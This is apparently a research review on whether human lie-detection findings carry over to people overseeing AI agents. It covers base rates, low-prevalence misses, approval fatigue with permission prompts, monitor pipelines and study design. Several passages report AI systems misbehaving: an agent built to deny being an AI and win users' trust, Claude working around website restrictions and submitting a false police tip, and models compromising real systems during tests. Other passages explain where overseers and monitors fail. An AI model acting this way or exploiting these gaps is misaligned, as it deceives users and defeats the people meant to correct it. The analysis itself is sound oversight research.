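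The leakage hypothesis gives no reason to expect an AI system to be easier to catch when more is at stake. It holds that fear or guilt escapes through a face or voice that the liar can't fully control. A chatbot that communicates in text has neither, and the hypothesis doesn't predict that its wording would become less convincing if it had more to lose. An overseer reading its messages is in the same position as the judges who had only a motivated liar's words, and higher stakes made detection harder for those judges.

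Mental effort is a more plausible source of clues, because an AI system that has to keep a complicated false story consistent might contradict itself, as a person might. But the complexity of a deception has little to do with the stakes. A system could hide a disastrous security flaw by answering "no" to a single question, or need pages of invented detail to mislead someone about a trivial matter.

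Higher stakes could still make AI deception more common. Ren and colleagues got models to lie by giving them a motive, so a stronger motive might produce more lies, though it wouldn't make any particular lie easier to recognise. A deception with larger consequences may also leave more evidence. For example, a large unauthorised payment appears in bank records, and somebody eventually misses the money. An overseer could find that evidence without noticing anything unusual in what the system wrote.

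Low-stakes studies of human liars may therefore understate how well people detect serious human lies, but studies of AI systems may not have the same problem. If anything, results from studies of high-stakes human lies could make people too optimistic about catching a deceptive AI.

### What happens when the judge has something to lose?

Real consequences could raise judges' d′ by making them examine the evidence more closely, or could change only their response bias, as the threshold rule predicts when one kind of mistake has worse consequences than the other. Researchers have rarely tested this by giving judges anything serious to lose. The students in Nairobi who could win more than a month's income worked longer but made almost as many reasoning errors, so high stakes don't guarantee better judgement.

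People who judge honesty for a living provide indirect evidence about bias. ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016), in *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?*, cite research in which police officers leaned towards calling people liars. They suggest that years of facing the dangers of a missed lie may have made the officers too suspicious. But Bond and DePaulo found no reliable difference between professionals and other people judging the same messages, so the officers' bias may not be typical.

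Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) show that suspicion can change while accuracy stays the same. Police investigators who judged prisoners' confessions tended to believe the prisoners were guilty. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants that half the confessions were false. The investigators lost this bias, but their accuracy didn't improve and they remained just as confident.

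### The cost of accusing someone

Ten Brinke and colleagues argue that people hold back from accusing others of lying because of the social risks. A false accusation can damage the relationship and make the accuser look rash or untrustworthy, and even a correct one may provoke an angry denial. The researchers propose that people often register a lie unconsciously but become aware of it only when being deceived would do them more harm than showing distrust. On this view, real consequences could improve d′ by making people aware of what they had already registered unconsciously.

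In one experiment, people worked in a group that contained a traitor. Nobody reported any suspicion during the task, but once the researchers revealed that there was a traitor, 66% identified the right person. In another study, reminding very trusting people of their own death raised their accuracy from 51.6% to 57.4%.

Neither result shows that the participants had unconsciously detected a lie at the time. People who learn that there was a traitor can search their memories for odd behaviour they had no reason to think about before. Other researchers dispute the evidence for unconscious lie detection, and ten Brinke and colleagues accept that its effects are modest. Many of the predictions they list, including several about judges in danger or under stress, had not been tested directly when they wrote. They also expect changes in what judges stand to lose to affect response bias as well as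 accuracy, and call for research on both.

von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, provide data that can separate the two. They asked 986 people to write one true and one false statement about their plans for the next weekend, with a £2 bonus if a judge believed the false one. Each of 2,040 crowd workers then judged a single statement. The judges knew that half the statements were false, earned 50p for a correct verdict, and knew that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus.

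The researchers divided the judges into four groups of 510. One group had no help. Another always saw the verdict of a lie-detection algorithm that the researchers had trained on the statements. A third group could buy the verdict for 5p. The fourth group received the same offer, but the algorithm turned out to be unavailable. The table shows hit rates, false-alarm rates and signal detection measures calculated from the published results for the first three groups and the algorithm.

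| Who judged | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without the algorithm | 16% | 23% | −0.26 | 0.88 | 46.5% |
| People who could buy its verdict | 33% | 31% | 0.04 | 0.47 | 50.8% |
| People who always saw its verdict | 37% | 24% | 0.37 | 0.52 | 56.5% |
| The algorithm alone | 81% | 47% | 0.94 | −0.40 | 66.9% |

Without the algorithm, judges accused only 19% of writers, even though they knew that half were lying. Their own pay can't explain this reluctance, because a correct accusation paid the same as a correct "true" verdict. A judge who was only guessing would have earned as much on average by accusing everyone. Judges may have wanted to avoid costing an honest writer the bonus, but every group had the same bonus rule, so the experiment doesn't show how much this consequence mattered.

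Offering the lie-detection algorithm for sale made people more willing to accuse others of lying, but they were still only about as accurate as guessing. Always showing people the algorithm's verdict did improve their accuracy, because the verdict was informative. Even then, they accepted reassuring verdicts more readily, agreeing with 87% of "true" verdicts but only 40% of "lie" verdicts.

Judges who bought the algorithm's verdict were much more willing to act on it, and made an accusation in 85% of cases where the verdict was "lie". Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that an algorithm may let people shift responsibility for an accusation onto it. But judges who expected to feel guilty about a false accusation were no more likely to buy the verdict. Those who thought the algorithm was better than people at detecting lies were more likely to buy it, so many buyers may have wanted the verdict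 because they trusted it.

### When an AI makes the accusation

Participants in the experiment by Loconte and colleagues were similarly reluctant to accept accusations. They saw an AI's verdict on a 100-point scale from deceptive to truthful and then gave their own. On average, they moved accusations 19 points towards "truthful" but verdicts of "truthful" only five points towards "deceptive".

People also moved furthest from the AI's most confident verdicts, possibly because the answer slider started in the middle of the scale. Someone who left most of their answers near the middle would end up furthest from the most extreme verdicts, even if they ignored the AI's confidence. The slider's starting position wouldn't explain why people resisted accusations so much more than reassurance.

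Their changes made the verdicts worse at separating lies from truths, as well as kinder. Loconte and colleagues measured performance by the chance that a randomly chosen lie would be rated more deceptive than a randomly chosen truth. That chance was 90% for the more accurate AI alone and 76% for the people who used it. Moving every rating by the same amount towards "truthful" would have left the figure at 90%, so a uniform shift can't explain the drop. Under the usual assumptions, the drop is equivalent to d′ falling from about 1.8 to 1.0.

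Setionago (2026) points out in *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* that the task was hypothetical and gave people no incentive to be accurate. Participants earned a flat £1.80, and nobody suffered from their mistakes. A real overseer would have more reason to investigate an alarm, but might also have more reason to fear making a false accusation.

People sometimes accept harsh verdicts from an AI. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which human experts were more likely to accept wrongly harsh decisions when they believed an AI had made them. Giving a student a low mark doesn't imply that the student is dishonest, so it may have fewer of the social consequences that deter people from calling someone a liar.

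### Are people reluctant to accuse a machine?

In both lie-detection experiments, an AI helped people judge other humans. An overseer may instead have to accuse the AI itself, and accusing an AI puts no friendship or bonus at risk.

The debate experiments by Michael and colleagues offer some evidence that people distrust a machine more readily than a person. When judges questioned a single adviser, they leaned towards disbelief if the adviser was an AI (a c of about −0.24) and towards belief if it was a person (0.46). The AI may also have argued less convincingly, which would have led judges to reject more of its answers, true or false. A better test would give judges identical messages and vary only whether they believed a person or an AI wrote them.

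Accusing a machine can still have social consequences because people build it, choose it and depend on it. An overseer who reports that an AI agent sabotaged a project may delay colleagues' work or embarrass the manager who bought the system. The overseer may also worry that if the report is wrong, nobody will take the next one seriously. A crowd worker who clicks "suspicious" on a transcript faces none of these consequences. Crowd workers might therefore accuse an AI more readily than an overseer would, even if the overseer is better at finding evidence.

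### Having to answer for a decision

People at work face accountability, the expectation of having to justify a decision to someone, more often than danger or a large payment. In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability improves thinking only under certain conditions. It works best when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy and how people reached their decision, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

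Accountability can also make judgement worse. People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to move towards it, and people who have already committed to a decision tend to defend it. An overseer who must justify each rejection to a manager eager to launch a product may learn to approve more, which shifts their response bias in the wrong direction. Lerner and Tetlock also found that accountability helps with errors caused by inattention but not with those that require special training to avoid.

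In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how accountability affected people's use of an automated aid during a simulated flight. The aid sometimes failed to report a problem or gave a wrong instruction. Participants who relied on it too heavily could miss the problem or follow the instruction even though more reliable information contradicted it. Participants made fewer of these errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

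This experiment suggests that real responsibility could improve sensitivity as well as change bias. The participants had reliable information, and accountability seems to have made them more likely to use it. An overseer with a trustworthy log of an AI agent's actions is in a similar position. However, the flight aid's errors were not deliberate. A deceptive system could influence which information its overseer sees, and careful checking would then help less.

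## How does day-to-day oversight of AI differ from a study?

Day-to-day oversight differs from a study even when the overseer knows the subject, wants to get things right and has to answer for mistakes. Deception is probably rare in ordinary use, so the overseer mostly reviews honest work, often while doing another task. But overseers have records, software and colleagues that most study judges lack.

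### When almost every session is honest

In most experiments on human liars, half the messages are lies, and about two-thirds of the transcripts that Xu and colleagues used were deceptive. In real use, the deceptive share may be one in thousands. An alarm is then less likely to be correct, even if the overseer is as skilled as the best judges in a study.

Imagine 100,000 sessions with an AI system, of which 1 in 1,000 is deceptive. The overseer has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. That gives a d′ of about 2.1, ten times the usual figure for judges of human liars. The overseer flags 80 of the 100 deceptive sessions, but also 9,990 of the 99,900 honest ones. The share of alarms that are right is

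80 / (80 + 9,990) = 0.8%

For any base rate b, hit rate H and false-alarm rate F, the share is

bH / [bH + (1 − b)F]

| Deceptive sessions | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are right | False alarms per correct alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 80% | 10% | 89% | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 10% | 0.8% | 125 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 1% | 7.4% | 12 |
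| 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 0.1% | 44% | 1.2 |

Cutting false alarms would make the alarms much more trustworthy, while catching every deception would barely help. At ten minutes per alarm, the overseer in the example would need almost 1,700 hours to investigate them all. An overseer who never raised an alarm would avoid this work and be right about 99.9% of sessions, compared with 90% for the overseer in the example. Overall accuracy is therefore a very poor measure of oversight when deception is rare.

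Nobody knows the true base rate of dishonesty, but *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model, gives one indication. Anthropic's automated monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than one in 500,000 of the model's responses. The share of sessions with such behaviour would be higher, because a session can contain many responses, and the figure leaves out any dishonesty the monitoring missed.

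The base rate of lies also affects measured accuracy in research on human liars, because judges are right about truths more often than about lies. Levine calls this the veracity effect. If only one message in 1,000 were a lie, the accuracy of Bond and DePaulo's judges would rise from 54% to 61%, though they would still miss more than half of the lies.

Levine, Clare and colleagues confirmed this pattern in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 people (*The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*). Accuracy rose steadily with the share of honest messages, whether judges took part in the conversation or only watched. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) therefore re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data, considering the usual even split between truths and lies.

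### People miss more of what they rarely see

These calculations assume that people catch the same share of deceptions however rare they are. Research on visual search suggests that they catch a smaller share when deceptions are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looked for a target that was present in either 50% or 1% of searches. They missed 7% of targets when targets were common and 30% when they were rare, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

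Some of this increase is reasonable, because the threshold for reporting a target should usually rise when targets are rare. But people also make avoidable mistakes. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes how people can get into the habit of answering "absent" too quickly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to lapses of attention.

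Experts make these mistakes too. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe) reports that specialists missed 30% of cancers during ordinary clinical work. They missed only 12% of the same cancers when the researchers presented them in a set where cancer was common, so the difference can't be due to harder images.

Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* adds that people have little voluntary control over this effect, so reminding yourself that a search is important may not help much. The title of the paper on intrinsic motivation indicates that motivation still matters, however. A committed overseer might miss fewer rare deceptions than a bored one but still miss more than a study with many deceptive items would predict.

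Particular kinds of deception will be rarer than deception as a whole. An overseer may have seen dozens of invented test results but never a hidden change to a payment. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, make a similar point about mammograms. About 0.5% show cancer, but one specific sign of possible cancer appears in fewer than 0.05%. Using data from millions of searches, they found that people are especially likely to miss items this rare.

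Spotting phishing e-mails is more like understanding a transcript than finding a shape in an image is. Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock had people handle 300 e-mails each, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were phishing attacks, depending on their group. The attacks were most likely to succeed when they were rarest. The security company Kaspersky points out that the study had only 33 participants, all students. People in the 1% group also received just three attacks each, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

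If the effect carries over to AI, safer systems could make their overseers worse at catching the deception that remains, because an overseer who encounters it only once a year would be poorly prepared to recognise it.

### Nobody tells the overseer when to look

Judges in a study usually know that they are looking for deception. In *Phishing for the Truth*, Parsons, Mccormac and colleagues (2013) tested how much this matters by asking 117 people to manage 50 e-mails in a role-play and telling only half of them that the study was about phishing. Those who knew took longer and managed the phishing e-mails better. Knowing raised their d′, a measure of how well they told phishing e-mails from genuine ones, and did not simply make them more suspicious.

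Surprisingly, people with formal training in information systems did worse overall, so technical knowledge was no substitute for a reason to look.

*The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, another phishing study, acknowledges that telling people an experiment's purpose makes them more suspicious and analytical. Its participants also had unlimited time, and half of their e-mails were phishing. The researchers explain that a realistic share would require many more e-mails. To see 20 deceptive items at a rate of 1 in 1,000, a judge would have to read about 20,000.

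*Documenting the Truth-Default* (2019) reports that people seldom assess honesty without a prompt, as truth-default theory predicts. A week-long experiment on scams shows how much they can overlook. In a romance-baiting scam, criminals spend weeks gaining someone's trust and then persuade them to put money into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) imitated the trust-building stage with 22 volunteers, who agreed to text each of two strangers for at least 15 minutes a day.

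The volunteers believed that both strangers were people, but one was an AI agent instructed to deny being an AI. It made typing errors, waited before replying and started conversations. On the seventh day, each stranger asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. 46% of the volunteers (about ten people) complied with the AI's request, and 18% (about four) complied with the human's.

That difference doesn't prove that an AI is better than a real scammer. The human partners had only six hours of training and did the chats as part of their ordinary jobs. They also recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app, which some volunteers may have found more useful.

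The volunteers' failure to recognise the AI is more relevant to oversight. Some briefly suspected it, but nearly all accepted its explanations. When it forgot a volunteer's name, the volunteer accepted its apology for being forgetful. Yet after the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers identified it.

Guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers, so the conversations contained plenty of evidence. But picking which of two partners is a machine is much easier than wondering, without a hint, whether either one is. Gressel and colleagues think hindsight also led people to reinterpret oddities they had previously explained away.

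People who are looking for one kind of deception can overlook another. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) invited 20 friends of one of the researchers to play a game. Each player chatted with two anonymous partners and had to decide which was their friend and which was an impostor. The researchers didn't tell them that the impostor was an AI supplied with the friend's old messages. Thirteen players picked the real friend, a result that could be due to chance.

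Afterwards, the researchers asked directly whether any player might have been an AI, and 6 of the 20 said they had suspected it. Fewer might have mentioned it without being asked. The researchers had no comparable figure for games with only human players, so some of the six might have said the same about a person. Several players had noticed repeated phrases or too many emojis. Those who didn't suspect an AI may have attributed these to a person doing a bad impression.

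An overseer could make the same kind of mistake. Someone checking whether an agent has leaked private data might notice a strange calculation but dismiss it as a harmless error because it has nothing to do with leaks.

### Clicking "approve" all day

Many people oversee AI agents by answering permission requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can ask the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

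Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work, though a plan can be unappealing without being dangerous. Many users avoid the smaller decisions altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off, whereas in a study somebody judges every item.

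To find out what users miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it.

If the testers rejected safe commands about as often as real users reject requests, their false-alarm rate was around 3%. That gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.8 and a strong bias towards approval (c of about 1.5). A tester with the same sensitivity and no bias would have caught 65% of the dangerous commands but also rejected 35% of the safe ones, which would make the assistant almost unusable. Because safe requests arrive constantly, people have little choice but to approve most of them quickly.

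The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like a *vigilance decrement*, the tendency to notice fewer rare signals the longer a person keeps watch. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that the signal in classic vigilance experiments appears only briefly. A permission request stays on the screen until someone answers it, so the testers had time to read it and probably stopped doing so. Part of the drop may be because people who approve everything without reading get through more requests, so they make up a larger share of the testers late in a session.

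*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking its output against other information. It can affect even the first decision of the day, and some participants showed it in the simulated flights run by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. Overseers are especially exposed to it when an AI agent summarizes its own work. If the summary doesn't mention that the agent deleted a file, nothing in it will prompt the overseer to check for deletions.

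The stakes were low in Anthropic's experiment too. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so approving a dangerous command had no consequences for them. The commands were also dangerous rather than deceptive. Anthropic published the results to support replacing manual approval with "auto mode", its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands and did equally well in long sessions.

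Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less directly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic didn't assign users to the two modes at random, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

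### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, describes what Claude did on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

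In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

A judge in a study who is shown the right transcript and asked whether the behaviour is suspicious might recognise a problem within minutes. In day-to-day oversight, the overseer first has to find the transcript, and a study's hit rate doesn't measure how well they would do that.

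Other incidents at Anthropic show how large that job can be. In July 2026, the company disclosed that its models had gained access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). People who believed the environment was isolated had little reason to check whether the attacks were hitting real targets.

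The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the later search for such cases, which found four incidents. Reading all the transcripts at one a minute would take a person about 4,000 years of full-time work. In its assessment of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic states that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of what it had done. A system that hid such evidence could be much harder to find, even with a search this large.

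### What overseers have that study judges lack

Software can screen every transcript and pass only the suspicious ones to a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors models for attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The alert prompts the overseer to look, so they don't have to notice the attempt on their own.

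A good filter can also make alarms much more likely to be right. An early version of auto mode checked actions in two stages. The first stage flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions, and a slower second check reduced this to 0.4%. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about 1% of the first stage's alarms would be right, compared with about 17% of those left after the second. But the second check also raised the share of bad actions that got through, from 6.6% to 17% on a small set of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted.

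Anthropic designed this check to ignore the agent's explanations so that they couldn't influence its decisions. It uses the user's messages and the agent's actions. Human overseers could similarly check the logs of what an agent did before reading its account. They may have to rely on such records more in future because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

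Adding a person to an automated check may help less than it seems. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those, or about 5%. They would have caught around 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

Working with colleagues doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried for reducing misses of rare targets, including having two people search together. The only one that worked was giving people occasional bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. Feedback is scarce in ordinary oversight, and without it, participants in a study by Jones and colleagues hardly learned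 to distrust an adviser that was always wrong.

Another approach is to mix known test cases into the work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that this can help, but in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the approach was no better at finding cancers than having two people read each scan. A second reader may therefore be worth the extra work, at least when the two work separately.

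Overseers often know more about the situation than a study judge does. Levine estimates that useful context can raise accuracy in judging human liars to as much as 75%, according to Social Science Space. In a 2001 study, students' accuracy rose from near chance to 69% when the interviews were about issues on their own campus. A programmer who has worked on a project for years could similarly notice that an agent had no reason to open a particular file.

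Finally, an overseer can take time to think about an alarm before judging it. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, argues that careful thought improves lie detection when the content of a message contains useful evidence. An agent's logs often contain such evidence.

In the example with 100,000 sessions, suppose that investigating an alarm confirms 95% of the real deceptions and clears 99% of the honest sessions. The overseer would then make 76 correct accusations and about 100 false ones, so 43% would be correct, compared with 0.8% without the investigations. However, someone would need the time to carry out more than 10,000 investigations, and they would still miss the 20 deceptive sessions that the overseer never flagged.

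## How can a study be designed so that its result applies to real overseers?

Researchers can't reproduce an overseer's whole job in an experiment, so they need to know which differences between the experiment and the job matter. Economists face a similar problem when they use experiments with students playing for small sums to predict how people behave in real markets. Looking at their long-running debate about this problem helps in judging which results from deception studies could apply to overseers.

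### The dispute over laboratory results

*What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* (Levitt and List, 2007) lists five influences on behaviour besides money: moral concerns, scrutiny by others, the context of the decision, who chooses to take part, and the size of the stakes. All five can differ between a laboratory and ordinary life. In one of List's experiments, sports-card dealers in a laboratory gave better cards to buyers who offered more, although the rules didn't require it. At a card show, where the dealers didn't know they were being studied, they gave better cards for higher offers only when they had a reputation to protect.

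Judges in a study may read more carefully than an overseer working alone because they know that researchers are watching, but they may also care less about mistakes that harm nobody. Their accuracy could therefore be higher or lower than an overseer's.

The economist Colin Camerer replied that researchers can change most features of a laboratory experiment to resemble a particular setting. He also argued that many experiments test general principles and don't need to predict behaviour in any particular setting, as Kessler and Vesterlund (2015) explain in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*. The second argument doesn't help much here, because anyone asking whether people can oversee AI systems has a particular setting in mind.

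Camerer also compared published results from the laboratory and the field. Leaving aside the card dealers, he found a clear difference in only one of six closely matched comparisons, according to *Generalizing from Lab Experiments* (2024), a student's term paper that criticises his reply. The student reanalysed the data from a comparison that Camerer had dismissed as inconclusive and found a significant difference. Small studies can easily miss such differences, so a count like Camerer's is weak evidence that laboratory results carry over to the field.

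*Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) argues that laboratory and field experiments measure different things and work best together. Researchers could apply this to oversight by changing one feature of a study at a time. They could show transcripts to crowd workers, then to professional overseers, then to overseers in their own software, and finally test overseers without warning during ordinary work. A large change in accuracy at one step would show which difference matters.

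### When a result carries over

Kessler and Vesterlund distinguish the size of an effect from its direction. Suppose a bonus raises judges' hit rate by ten percentage points in a study. Overseers will gain the same ten points only if the bonus's effect doesn't depend on other conditions. The bonus will still raise their hit rate by some amount as long as those conditions don't cancel or reverse its effect.

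An accuracy figure is hard to apply to real overseers because it depends on all of a study's conditions at once. For a hit rate of 65% to apply, the study has to match the overseers' job in the kinds of deception, the judges' knowledge, the available records and time, and whether anyone has told the judges to look for deception. It also has to match the share of deceptive items and how serious misses are relative to false alarms. Sensitivity (d′) depends less on these last two conditions, although people also become less attentive when deception is rare.

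An effect can even reverse direction between a study and real oversight. In the earlier example, judges maximising a bonus for correct verdicts caught 84% of deceptions when half the items were deceptive, but 32% when 5% were. If the same judges caught 60% on flat pay whatever the share of deceptive items, the bonus would raise the detection rate in a typical study and lower it in a job where deception is rare.

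Kessler and Vesterlund know of no case in which the differences that Levitt and List describe reversed an effect. But they discuss charity auctions in which everyone pays their bid, including the losers. In the laboratory, these auctions raised more money than other methods, but in the field they raised less because real donors could stay away. Experiments on oversight can also leave out the choice not to take part. A judge in a study has to give a verdict on every transcript, whereas many users of AI agents switch permission requests off. A warning that improves verdicts in a study could make oversight worse in practice if it annoys people enough to disable it.

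### Crossing pay, expertise and stakes

Most existing studies can't separate the effects of pay, expertise and stakes because their judges differ in several ways at once. A crossed design would include every combination of the three. With two levels of each, it would need eight groups of judges, all reading the same transcripts of AI agents writing software.

Half the judges would receive flat pay, and half would receive a bonus based on a proper scoring rule, which rewards them for reporting their true confidence. The flat payment should equal the average earnings with the bonus, so that the groups differ in what they are paid for, not how much they earn. Half of all the judges would be programmers. For half of all the judges, each wrong verdict would take £1 from a real donation to charity. Misses and false alarms should cost the charity the same amount, because unequal costs would give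 judges a reason to change their response bias.

| Comparison | What a difference in d′ would suggest |
|---|---|
| Bonus and flat pay | Judges on flat pay leave usable evidence unused |
| Programmers and others | Programming knowledge helps, or programmers differ in some other useful way |
| Donation at risk and no donation | Consequences for others make judges check better |
| Effect of the bonus on programmers and on others | Extra effort is worth more to people with the right knowledge |
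| Effect of the bonus with and without a donation at risk | Pay matters more, or less, when someone else depends on the verdict |

The fourth comparison tests whether the effects of effort and knowledge multiply. Suppose a bonus raises the share of transcripts that judges properly inspect from 40% to 80%. If programmers catch sabotage in 80% of the sabotaged transcripts they properly inspect, and non-programmers in 20%, the bonus raises the share of sabotage caught from 32% to 64% for programmers, but only from 8% to 16% for non-programmers. A study of only non-programmers might wrongly suggest that pay hardly matters.

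Researchers can randomly assign pay and consequences, but not programming experience. To isolate the effect of knowledge, they could give a random half of the non-programmers a plain explanation of what each piece of code does. They could also include some sabotage that anyone can find by comparing an action with its instructions. Every judge can read both these transcripts and ones that require programming knowledge, so this needs no extra groups.

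### How many judgments?

Suppose researchers want to tell 54% accuracy, the usual figure for human lies, from 59%. They want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, and use the conventional 5% significance level. The number of independent judgments they need in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.54 and p₂ = 0.59, this gives about 1,540. A ten-point difference, between 54% and 64%, would need only about 380.

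Judgments by the same person aren't fully independent, because some people are better judges than others. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike one person's results are. If each person makes m judgments, researchers have to multiply the sample by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each person makes 18 judgments and the correlation between judgments by the same person is 0.05, the design effect is 1.85, meaning the study needs 1.85 times as many judgments as it would if they were all independent. Each group then needs about 2,850 judgments, or 159 people. Xu and colleagues collected at most three verdicts on each of their 306 deception transcripts, or at most 918 in total.

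The true correlation could be quite different from 0.05. People differ so little in judging human lies that the correlation may be close to zero. They could differ much more in judging code, and a correlation of 0.20 would raise the requirement to about 6,800 judgments per group.

A crossed design uses judges efficiently because each one counts in all three main comparisons. With a correlation of 0.05, eight groups of 40 judges would be enough to detect a five-point effect of pay, expertise or stakes. Testing whether a bonus helps programmers five points more than it helps others takes about four times as many judges, or 1,280, because the test compares two uncertain differences.

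Realistic reviews would make such a study expensive. Xu and colleagues paid £15 an hour, so 2,850 judgments of three minutes each cost about £2,100. If programmers earned £80 an hour and spent half an hour on each transcript, the same number of judgments would cost £114,000.

### How many transcripts?

A large number of judges can't make up for a small number of senders. In *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size*, Levine, Daiku and Masip (2021) used data from 50 people who judged one another's true and false answers to everyday questions. They repeatedly simulated small experiments by sampling from the 19,348 judgments to see how much average accuracy varied.

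| Senders | Judges | Total judgments | Standard deviation of average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 6.2 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.0 points |
| 25 | 40 | 1,000 | 2.0 points |

Doubling the number of judges for a single sender barely made the result more accurate, because it still depended on whether that sender was easy to read. Levine, Daiku and Masip recommend at least 500 judgments in total, and at least 20 senders with 50 judges to keep the result within ten points of the true average. A study looking for a five-point difference needs more than that.

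AI transcripts may vary even more than human senders, since one agent may announce its sabotage in a comment and another may hide it in a single character. Suppose the share of judges who are right about a transcript varies across transcripts with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. With 64 transcripts, as in the SHADE-Arena test portion, the judges' average accuracy would have a margin of error of about seven points, even with unlimited judges. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 384 transcripts.

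If two groups of judges read the same transcripts, much of this variation cancels out when researchers compare the groups, so the comparison is more dependable than either group's accuracy alone. But the result may still apply only to the kind of deception in those transcripts. A hundred transcripts from one model with one hidden goal are more like a hundred messages from one liar than messages from a hundred liars. Researchers should use several models, goals and tasks, and their statistical analysis should treat both transcripts and judges as samples from larger populations.

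### Planting test cases in real work

Researchers can avoid many of the problems of an artificial study by testing overseers while they work. Airports already do this with baggage screeners. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. Screeners press a button if they suspect a threat, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was planted.

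Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences rather than luck. When the average hit rate was below 90%, about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups. Decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining, call for at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. A reliability of 0.9 required 357 images per screener in the first half-year and 728 in the last, because by then most screeners were finding nearly all the planted threats and their scores hardly differed.

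Screeners with higher hit rates on planted images were also better at finding real prohibited items that people tried to smuggle through the checkpoint. The odds of finding the real item were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in a screener's hit rate on planted images. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, which was lower than their hit rate on planted images. Hit rates on planted images therefore helped to identify the better screeners but overestimated how often screeners found real items.

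It is less clear whether planted images keep people alert. They should help, because they make threats more common and provide feedback, and hit rates at the airport rose over the four years. But Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become better at finding threats or had learned to recognise the stored images.

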